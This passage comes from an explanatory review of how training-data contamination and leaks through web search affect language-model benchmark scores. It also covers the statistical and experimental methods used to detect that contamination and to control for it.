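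"Contamination" is a misleading word for this, since a model can know the minimum age for senators without having seen the test question. The table also suggests that few of the models had seen the fact-checkers' articles. If leaked articles were the main cause, GPT-5.2 should have had more flagged claims than GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends almost two years earlier, but it had fewer. Qwen3.5-122B may be an exception, because its cutoff is unknown and its data may run into late 2025.

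The differences in accuracy are hard to interpret too. He et al. attribute them to contamination, and they checked that the flagged claims resembled the others in topic and style. But a claim about a well-known law or a famous walrus is probably also easier to look up. Qwen3.5-122B changed its line of search less often on flagged claims (0.89 times per claim, against 1.24 for the rest). This could be because its training had already provided information about where to look, or because the first search found the answer.

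A better way to date a question is to ask when someone could first have worked out the answer. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, define the date of a statement *c* this way:

$$\tau(c) = \inf\{\,t : c \in K(t) \text{ or } c \text{ is derivable from } K(t)\,\}$$

*K(t)* is everything publicly known at time *t*, and "inf" means the earliest time that meets the condition. Under this definition, the walrus story dates from 2022, and the conclusion that Barron Trump will be too young in 2028 dates from 2006, when he was born. Both claims circulated in late 2025 but would count as pre-cutoff for all the models with a known cutoff.

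An answer that predates the training cutoff spoils a test of whether a model can research breaking news. It does much less harm to a test of reasoning, unless someone had already published the reasoning too, as with the old theorem in Neri and Powell's paper.

### Answers that a model finds during the test

A model with web access can find an answer that wasn't in its training data. This is a particular problem in backtesting, where a model is supposed to forecast events whose outcomes are already known, using only information from before a chosen date. Researchers usually try to enforce that date with a search engine's date filter.

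El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well search engines' date filters work. They took 393 questions from Metaculus, restricted Google to pages from before each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%.

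One cause is that a page keeps its original date when someone updates it. For a question from 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another long-range missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database dated 2017 that listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a link beside the text to news of a launch in December 2023. Some pages also give the wrong date for their last update. Even a missing fact can be a clue, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war.

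Filtering the pages more strictly would not remove every clue, because later events also affect which old pages a search engine ranks highly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results were about conflict in the Middle East, although the date was not associated with the war between Israel and Hamas until 2023. A similar search for "June 18" returned ordinary pages about the date.

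El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped GPT-OSS-120B on 93 questions from 2025. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with pages that contained no later information, so the clean pages barely helped. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. With only the pages that leaked a lot, the model scored 0.108. The effect would be smaller in ordinary use, because a model would normally see those few pages among dozens of harmless ones, and because the researchers had chosen questions for which at least one page gave the answer away.

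Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning depends on leaked information. They split its written explanation into single claims, searched for the earliest date of each, and marked a claim as leaked if that date came after the chosen date. They then weighted each claim by its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the prediction score across all possible orders of introducing the claims.

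Suppose a model predicts that a central bank will raise interest rates in June, and the chosen date is 1 May. Claim A is that inflation rose in March, and claim B is that the bank announced the rise on 12 June. Claim A alone improves the score by 0.1, B alone by 0.3, and both together by 0.5. A therefore adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, which gives it a weight of 0.15. B adds 0.3 or 0.4, so its weight is 0.35. The leakage rate is the leaked share of the total weight:

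$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|} = \frac{0.35}{0.15 + 0.35} = 70\%$$

Here φ_i is the weight of claim *i*, and ℓ_i is 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average rates for three models. All of them were told the chosen date, and the search had a date filter.

| Model | Resolved before cutoff, no search | Resolved before cutoff, with search | Resolved after cutoff, no search | Resolved after cutoff, with search |
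|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 13.1% | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% | 8.9% | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 18.5% |

The last two columns matter most for before-and-after tests. None of the models could have learned the outcomes of these events in training. Their leakage was close to zero without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with it, so nearly all of the leakage with search must have come from the pages they found. A post-cutoff question therefore gives little protection against leakage if the model can search the web.

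These rates may be somewhat too high because Zhang and colleagues dated vague claims as late as possible, so a claim about "2023" counts as information from 31 December. The low rates without search show that the method seldom wrongly flags what a model recalls from memory, but explanations based on web pages probably contain more dates that it could misjudge.

A leakage rate also doesn't measure how much the leak raises the score. In a further test, Qwen3.5-35B ranked shares by their returns in the six months from 1 December 2019, just before the pandemic. Date-filtered search raised its leakage rate from 26.0% to 73.3%, but its score rose only from 0.704 to 0.724, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation with the true ranking. When the model estimated basketball players' salaries, search hardly changed the leakage rate (from 58.5% to 61.7%), but the score rose from 0.635 to 0.889.

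The researchers also built a system that checks each claim and bases the final prediction only on those that pass. For questions resolved before the cutoff, the system cut Qwen3.5-35B's leakage rate with search from 13.1% to 1.8%, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web from the right date instead. Someone has to save that copy in advance, and the search engine must not rank its pages using later information.

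### How long a question stays new

Refreshed benchmarks continually add questions so that models are less likely to have trained on them. *LiveBench*, one of the best known, draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and its questions have objective answers that a computer can mark. It also includes harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks, which put new questions in a familiar format. According to a guide to running the test, UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench*, the whole set changes every six months, and its creators delay publishing the newest questions.

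Anthropic's training cutoffs moved from August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with a cutoff of June. A question published in March 2026 therefore came after Fable 5's cutoff but before that of its successor, which was released less than three months later.

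Suppose a benchmark replaces all its questions every April and October. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, the newest set would have been from April, before the model's cutoff, so its date would not guarantee that any of the questions were new to the model. Keeping the April set unpublished would help, but the competition problems and news articles it was drawn from might still be in the training data. The developer also receives the questions whenever someone tests its model over the internet. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI obtained the FOMC dataset this way.

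Constantly updating a benchmark takes a lot of work, and not every project keeps it up. He et al. had to build their own set of recent claims partly because XFACTA, a refreshed fact-checking benchmark, had not been updated since August 2025. Changing the questions also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

### Private and contamination-resistant tests

Evaluators can instead use questions that developers can't train on, whatever their date. Chen and colleagues review several ways to protect a public test. Its creators can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it, but this works only if developers want to. They can encrypt the questions, which fails if the key leaks. Or they can publish the questions and keep the answers secret, but then other researchers can't check the marking or study the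 errors in detail.

A fully private test keeps the questions secret as well. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that this requires an evaluator everyone trusts and makes testing slower and more expensive, especially for small open-source projects. Either the developer hands over the model, which companies rarely want to do, or the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's servers, where they may no longer be secret.

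Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. Most chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into lists of numbers, layer by layer. Once a chatbot has processed a question, it can write an answer using only some stored numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, and the state of the last token just before the final layer. Ordinary training requires the tokens themselves, so the test's creators would publish the stored numbers and the correct answer but not the question.

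This proposal would have substantial drawbacks. The numbers work only with the model that produced them, so evaluators would have to translate them for every other model, probably with some loss of accuracy. Without compression, 100,000 tokens take up about 50 gigabytes for one small Llama model. For some types of transformer, attackers can reconstruct the text from the numbers. People could not read the questions to look for mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified. The method also suits single questions much better than long conversations or agents.

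The method also requires access to a model's internal calculations. Outsiders have this access for open models but not for the leading commercial ones, whose training data is the most secret. For those, they would still need the developer's help. Hiding a question also doesn't make its answer new, since a model could still answer one about Barron Trump's age from facts it learned years ago.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

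The most direct solution is for developers to disclose their training data. The research institute Ai2 does this for its Olmo models, so Marone, who worked on *Dated Data*, could say with confidence what was or was not in it. But he says such huge collections are still very hard to analyse. A search for the exact wording of a question would miss a paraphrase, a translation or a set of separate facts that together give the answer.

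Developers could also save dated versions of a model. For example, they could train three copies in the same way on equal amounts of text, ending in December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. If all three did equally well on older questions but only the third did well on questions from May 2026, the extra months of data would be the likely reason. Every copy would get the same questions, so a difference in difficulty could not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues list several small research models trained on text up to a fixed date. But each new cutoff requires another training run, which would be extremely expensive for a leading chatbot.

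If outsiders can download a model, they can establish the latest possible date of its training data without the developer's help. As *LLMLagBench* notes, that date is the model's release date, because nobody can add knowledge to a file already on other people's computers. By contrast, a company can update a model on its own servers at any time. Researchers could therefore download a model, disconnect it from the web, and write questions about later events. Forecasting questions come close to this, though the bots usually have access to the news. A logic puzzle written after the download is less certain to be new, because someone may have published the same puzzle years earlier with different names.

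## Whether old and new questions are comparable

Even if the model has seen none of the new questions, the cutoff gap may reflect differences between the two sets of questions as well as any benefit from exposure. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't separate its causes.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports how well several models forecast 208 events. Every model with enough events settled before its training cutoff to allow a comparison did better on those events than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to contamination, but the earlier events may also have been easier to predict.

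*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* is more cautious. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74.4% of the earlier tests and 72.8% of the later ones, a gap of −1.6 points with a 95% interval from −8.5 to +5.3. This doesn't show that contamination added at most 8.5 points, because the two groups also differ in how many papers they cover, and possibly in difficulty. If the later topics were ten points easier, contamination could have added 11.6 points to the earlier score and the gap would still be −1.6.

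Researchers can control for such differences in several ways. The weakest is to sort the questions by difficulty, and the strongest is to choose the model's training data themselves.

### Matching questions by difficulty

The simplest control is to compare old and new questions of about the same difficulty. To measure difficulty, Roberts and colleagues used Codeforces' ratings in their regression, and Li and Flanigan used the scores of fine-tuned models. The measure can't be based on the tested model's scores, because exposure to the old questions may have raised them.

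Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) rated difficulty by hand in *FIRE-Bench*, which has 30 main tasks, each based on a published paper about the behaviour of language models. An AI agent gets the paper's research question, such as how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. It must design an experiment, run it and report what it found. An F1 score compares the claims in the agent's conclusion with those in the paper.

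The researchers scored each task from 1 to 3 on how many stages the study needs, how carefully it must rule out misleading explanations, and how complex the analysis is. They then added the three scores, counting a total of 3 or 4 as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. The table gives the average F1 scores for two models, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Gap |
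|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | −16.8 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | +1.7 |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | +9.4 |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) | −0.7 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) | −21.4 |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) | +8.4 |

Neither model did consistently better on older tasks than on newer ones of the same difficulty. GPT-5 averaged about 44 on tasks from before the cutoff and 30 on those from after it, a drop of about 15 points. But six of the seven easy tasks were from before the cutoff. If we average the gaps within the three difficulty bands, weighted by their number of tasks, the drop is about 7 points.

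The margins of error are very wide. GPT-5's drop on medium tasks could be anywhere from zero to about 47 points, and it shrank from 21 points to 7 when the researchers added ten tasks from other areas of machine learning. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude only that there is no strong sign of contamination.

They also argue that remembering a paper would not be enough, since an agent still has to write and run working code. This argument is less convincing because the score depends only on the conclusion, so an agent that remembered the published finding could report it even if its own experiment was poor.

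Matching tasks in pairs has similar limits. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compares how well models find the right file to change in benchmark tasks and in similar public tasks. Models did better on the benchmark tasks in every estimate, but none of the main confidence intervals for the gap excluded zero. The researchers add that such a gap would not by itself show that contamination was the cause.

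### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Another control is to give the same questions to a model with a later cutoff. In an invented example, Model A's cutoff falls between two sets of questions, and it scores 60% on the old set and 48% on the new one. Model B's cutoff comes after both sets, and it scores 66% and 62%. Model B could have seen both sets in training, so its drop of 4 points suggests that the new questions are harder. Subtracting that drop from Model A's leaves an estimate of the effect of exposure:

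$$(48 - 60) - (62 - 66) = -12 - (-4) = -8 \text{ points}$$

Economists call this method difference in differences. Huang, Lin and colleagues followed the same logic when they compared GPT-4 with GPT-4-turbo on Codeforces problems. The method assumes that both models' scores would have dropped by the same amount if their exposure had been the same. That assumption fails if Model B is better at hard questions.

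Suppose that exposure has no effect, and that 80% of the old questions are easy but only 60% of the new ones are.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Old set | New set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 12% | 60% | 48% | −12 |
| Model B | 70% | 50% | 66% | 62% | −4 |

The two models are about equally good at easy questions, but Model B is far better at hard ones, so its score drops less on the harder set. The calculation still gives −8, although neither model gained anything from exposure. This can realistically happen, because a model with a later cutoff is usually also more capable.

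One way to check the assumption is to compare the models on two other sets, one easier and one harder, that were both released before either model's cutoff. If Model A's score drops more than Model B's from the easier set to the harder one, the −8 is suspect. Even if the models pass this check, the estimate may include the effect of missing facts, since Model B's training data also contains news that is missing from Model A's.

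*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applies the method to seven models' readings of companies' earnings calls. DeepSeek's and Qwen's cutoffs fell during 2024, so the researchers used the other five models to estimate how much readings changed from month to month for other reasons. After accounting for those changes, they found that DeepSeek's disagreement with the other models increased by 0.020, which is very small compared with the average disagreement of 0.46. They found no clear change for Qwen.

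The comparison is much more convincing when the models differ only in the date of their training data. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used eight models with the same design and training method, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. If copies of a test spread across the web after its release, models trained on later pages should assign higher probability to its correct answers. Several well-known tests came out during those years, so the paper could compare the change on each of them with the change on tests that were not released in that period.

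They found no such effect. The correct answers became very slightly less probable after release, and the models' preference for them over the wrong options did not change detectably (p = 0.34). This may be because the training data contained few of the questions with their answers. In a search of 55 billion tokens of that data, only 2% to 3% of the questions shared a long run of words with it, and most matches came from the pages the questions were based on, such as WikiHow articles, rather than from answer keys.

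The search covered only a sample of the data, so Su and colleagues can't rule out leaks. Their models also have only 4 billion parameters and have had no post-training. The lack of post-training matters because a leak can have little visible effect on a base model and still raise its scores after post-training.

### How many questions a test needs

A fair comparison can still fail because it has too few questions. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of questions needed in each set is approximately

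$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{d^2}$$

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the accuracies on the two sets, and *d* is the gap between them, written as a fraction. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With accuracy near 50%, the expression in square brackets is about 0.5. For a gap of 5 points, *n* is about 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or 1,570 questions in each set.

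| Gap to detect | Questions needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 2 points | about 9,810 |

With 200 questions in each set, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more, and detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. The early Codeforces studies could easily detect drops of 40 or 70 points, but detecting the gaps of a few points reported for newer models takes far larger tests than most researchers have used.

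When one set of questions is much smaller than the other, a comparison between them is less precise than the total number of questions suggests. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a small Qwen model was right on 55.6% of 27 earlier events and 39.8% of 181 later ones. Comparing these sets is about as precise as comparing two sets of 47 events each, which is enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 29 points or more. The observed gap was 16 points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 20.

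Asking each question several times reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't replace having more questions. The two-model comparison can need up to twice as many questions, because it subtracts one uncertain gap from another. It usually needs fewer than that, because both models answer the same questions and some of the chance differences cancel.

### Planting test questions in training data

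The strongest way to measure the effect of exposure is to train two copies of a model, put test questions in the training data of only one, and compare their scores. Both copies take the same test, so differences between old and new questions do not affect the comparison.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) compared clean and contaminated copies of small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. They trained each copy on a further 25 billion tokens. For the contaminated copies, the first 2 billion of these tokens included the test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks), with each question appearing five times. They then gave both copies ordinary post-training on separate practice questions, using either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning.

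The contaminated copy's scores jumped soon after it was trained on the questions, then fell to about the clean copy's level as training continued. The gap reappeared after post-training, although the post-training data contained none of the leaked questions. The contaminated models then led by more than 2 points in all but one case, and by up to 4 points. A leak that seems harmless in a base model can therefore raise the scores of the chatbot made from it.

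The researchers also tested the models on two benchmarks they had not leaked. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked tests, and this difference was greater in larger models. After reinforcement learning, their lead on the leaked tests was usually smaller, but they also did better on the other two. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill.

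That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The other mathematics test, GSMPlus, consists of altered GSM8K problems, so remembering the originals could help with it directly. The gaps are also small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the researchers' formula gives a margin of error of almost 4 points when accuracy is near 50%. That margin is probably a little too wide because both copies answered the same problems, and most of the gaps are in the same direction. But the margin also leaves out the variation from repeating the training.

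If reinforcement learning spreads the benefit of exposure from old questions to new ones, a before-and-after test will underestimate that benefit. For example, exposure might raise a model's score by 4 points on the old questions and 2 on the new ones, which would widen the gap between them by only 2 points.

The effect also depends on how often a question appears in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted questions from seven benchmarks between 4 and 144 times each. More repetitions raised accuracy, and the model forgot some of what it had learned as training continued. The researchers suspected that one of their results came from differences between the groups of questions, so experiments that plant questions still need fair comparisons.

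*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two copies of a model on the same task, one trained on the task's answer and one not. In each task, the model has to complete a database query or a Python program by choosing one of four values. The right value is arbitrary, so the model can learn it only from training. Singh trained one copy of each model on the answers to half the tasks and the other copy on the answers to the rest.

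| Model and task | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Effect | Effect after rewording | Effect after restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

Without the answers, the models did no better than guessing, as expected. Exposure to the answers helped in every case, and rewording the task hardly reduced the benefit. This is further evidence that rewriting a question does not necessarily remove contamination. *CleanScore* (2026) reports something similar. Leaking 100 GSM8K questions to a model raised its accuracy by 15 points on the leaked wording and by 8.5 points on new versions of the same questions.

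Singh's experiment is very good evidence that exposure can raise scores, but not of how much it raises them in practice. The training data repeated each answer dozens of times, and Singh chose settings that limited how strongly the extra training affected the model. A capable model can also often work out the answers to real test questions without having seen them.

### Detecting exposure from a model's confidence

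Outsiders can't add questions to the training data of a finished commercial chatbot, but they can look for signs that a model was trained on a test. That would let them do without dates. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, CoDeC, which uses examples in the prompt.

An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model to predict another item from that dataset, because it reveals the format, vocabulary and style. If the model has already learned the dataset, the example tells it little and may disrupt what it has memorised. CoDeC measures how probable the model finds each item, first alone and then after another item chosen at random from the same dataset. The score is the share of items that become less probable:

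$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\log P(x_i \mid \text{example}) < \log P(x_i)\big]$$

Here log *P* is the average log-probability of the item's tokens, and the bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the example makes 850 of 1,000 items less probable, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. They found that most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, for example because their items are so varied that seeing one doesn't help the model predict another.

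CoDeC was tested on models with public training data, using datasets the models had seen and datasets published after the models' training cutoffs. For a randomly chosen pair of one seen and one unseen dataset, the seen one had the higher CoDeC score 99.9% of the time. For a simpler method based on how well the model predicts the text, the figure was 75.7%.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because the comparison is itself a before-and-after test. The seen datasets were parts of large training collections, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news, so the two groups differed in more than whether the model had seen them. A high CoDeC score also doesn't prove that the test itself was in the training data. Training a model on some questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, sharply raised its CoDeC score on other MMLU questions it had never seen. CoDeC therefore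 seems to detect familiarity with a kind of question, which is closer to task contamination.

It also requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which commercial chatbots often don't provide.

### How far to trust the detectors

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024, *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight assumptions behind the methods. Two of these assumptions are that a model can continue text it was trained on word for word, and that it assigns higher probability to that text than to other text. Earlier research and their own experiments showed that six of the eight can fail.

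In those experiments, Fu and colleagues tested three of the assumptions on models with known training data. On text from pretraining, the detectors performed close to chance. Their average scores ranged from 49.0 to 53.3 across the datasets shown, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On text used in fine-tuning, results varied widely, and one detector scored 99.4 on one dataset.

The reviewers then compared seen text from one subject with unseen text from another. The detector's accuracy now depended mainly on which subject was easier to predict. It appeared to work well when the seen text was easier and did worse than chance when the seen text was harder. A detector's results, like those of a before-and-after test, can therefore reflect a difference in difficulty rather than exposure.

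Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models. In 335 checks with a known answer, the methods were right 201 times (60%). Some of the other 134 results were inconclusive rather than wrong.

CoDeC often failed to identify which part of a dataset a model had been trained on. In one experiment, the researchers took training and test portions from four parts of the data used for the Pythia models. CoDeC flagged both portions every time, so it was right in half of the 32 checks. CoDeC's creators present it as a measure of familiarity with a whole dataset, so this test is stricter than they intended. But benchmark users need to know whether the test questions leaked, and CoDeC can't reliably detect that.

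A method called LLM Dataset Inference did better in that experiment, with 28 correct results out of 32. It combines many weak signs of memorization and compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen. But for all three sizes of OLMo 2, it wrongly flagged questions from the training splits of MMLU and a reading test called DROP as seen. The researchers suggest these questions differed in difficulty or style from the test questions used for comparison.

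The third method uses a small language model to write the comparison texts, so it doesn't need a set of unseen questions. When the model was trained on only 2,000 texts, its imitations were easy to tell from real text, and the method was right in 12 of 32 checks. With nearly all the data, it was right in 23, but a typical benchmark is far too small to provide that much text.

A model that writes out a test question it wasn't given provides stronger evidence of a leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some recent base models, when shown a few examples from a benchmark, produce other complete questions from it with their options and answers. The paper proposes recalculating each score with every leaked question marked wrong. If a model gets 80% right and 10% of the questions are leaked ones it answered correctly, its adjusted score is 70%. This probably overcorrects for the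 detected leaks, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it doesn't correct for undetected ones.

When a detector finds nothing, the test may be clean or the detector may be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many questions a detector needs for an 80% chance of finding a leak:

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

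Here α is the share of the questions that leaked, and *e* is the average difference between the detector's scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If *e* is 0.5 and every question leaked, about 25 questions are enough. If only one in ten leaked, the detector needs about 2,470, more than many benchmarks contain. The formula is only a rough guide, and in the researchers' trials it was unreliable when the sample size it gave was small.

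Shihab and colleagues also recommend checking whether a program that sees only the text, not the model's behaviour, can tell the seen questions from the unseen ones. If it can, the two sets differ in some other way, and that difference could explain the detector's result. Six of their own comparisons failed this check because the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. The same check would be useful for the old and new questions in a before-and-after test, once obvious clues such as dates are removed. Passing it would not prove that the sets were equally hard, because questions that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty.
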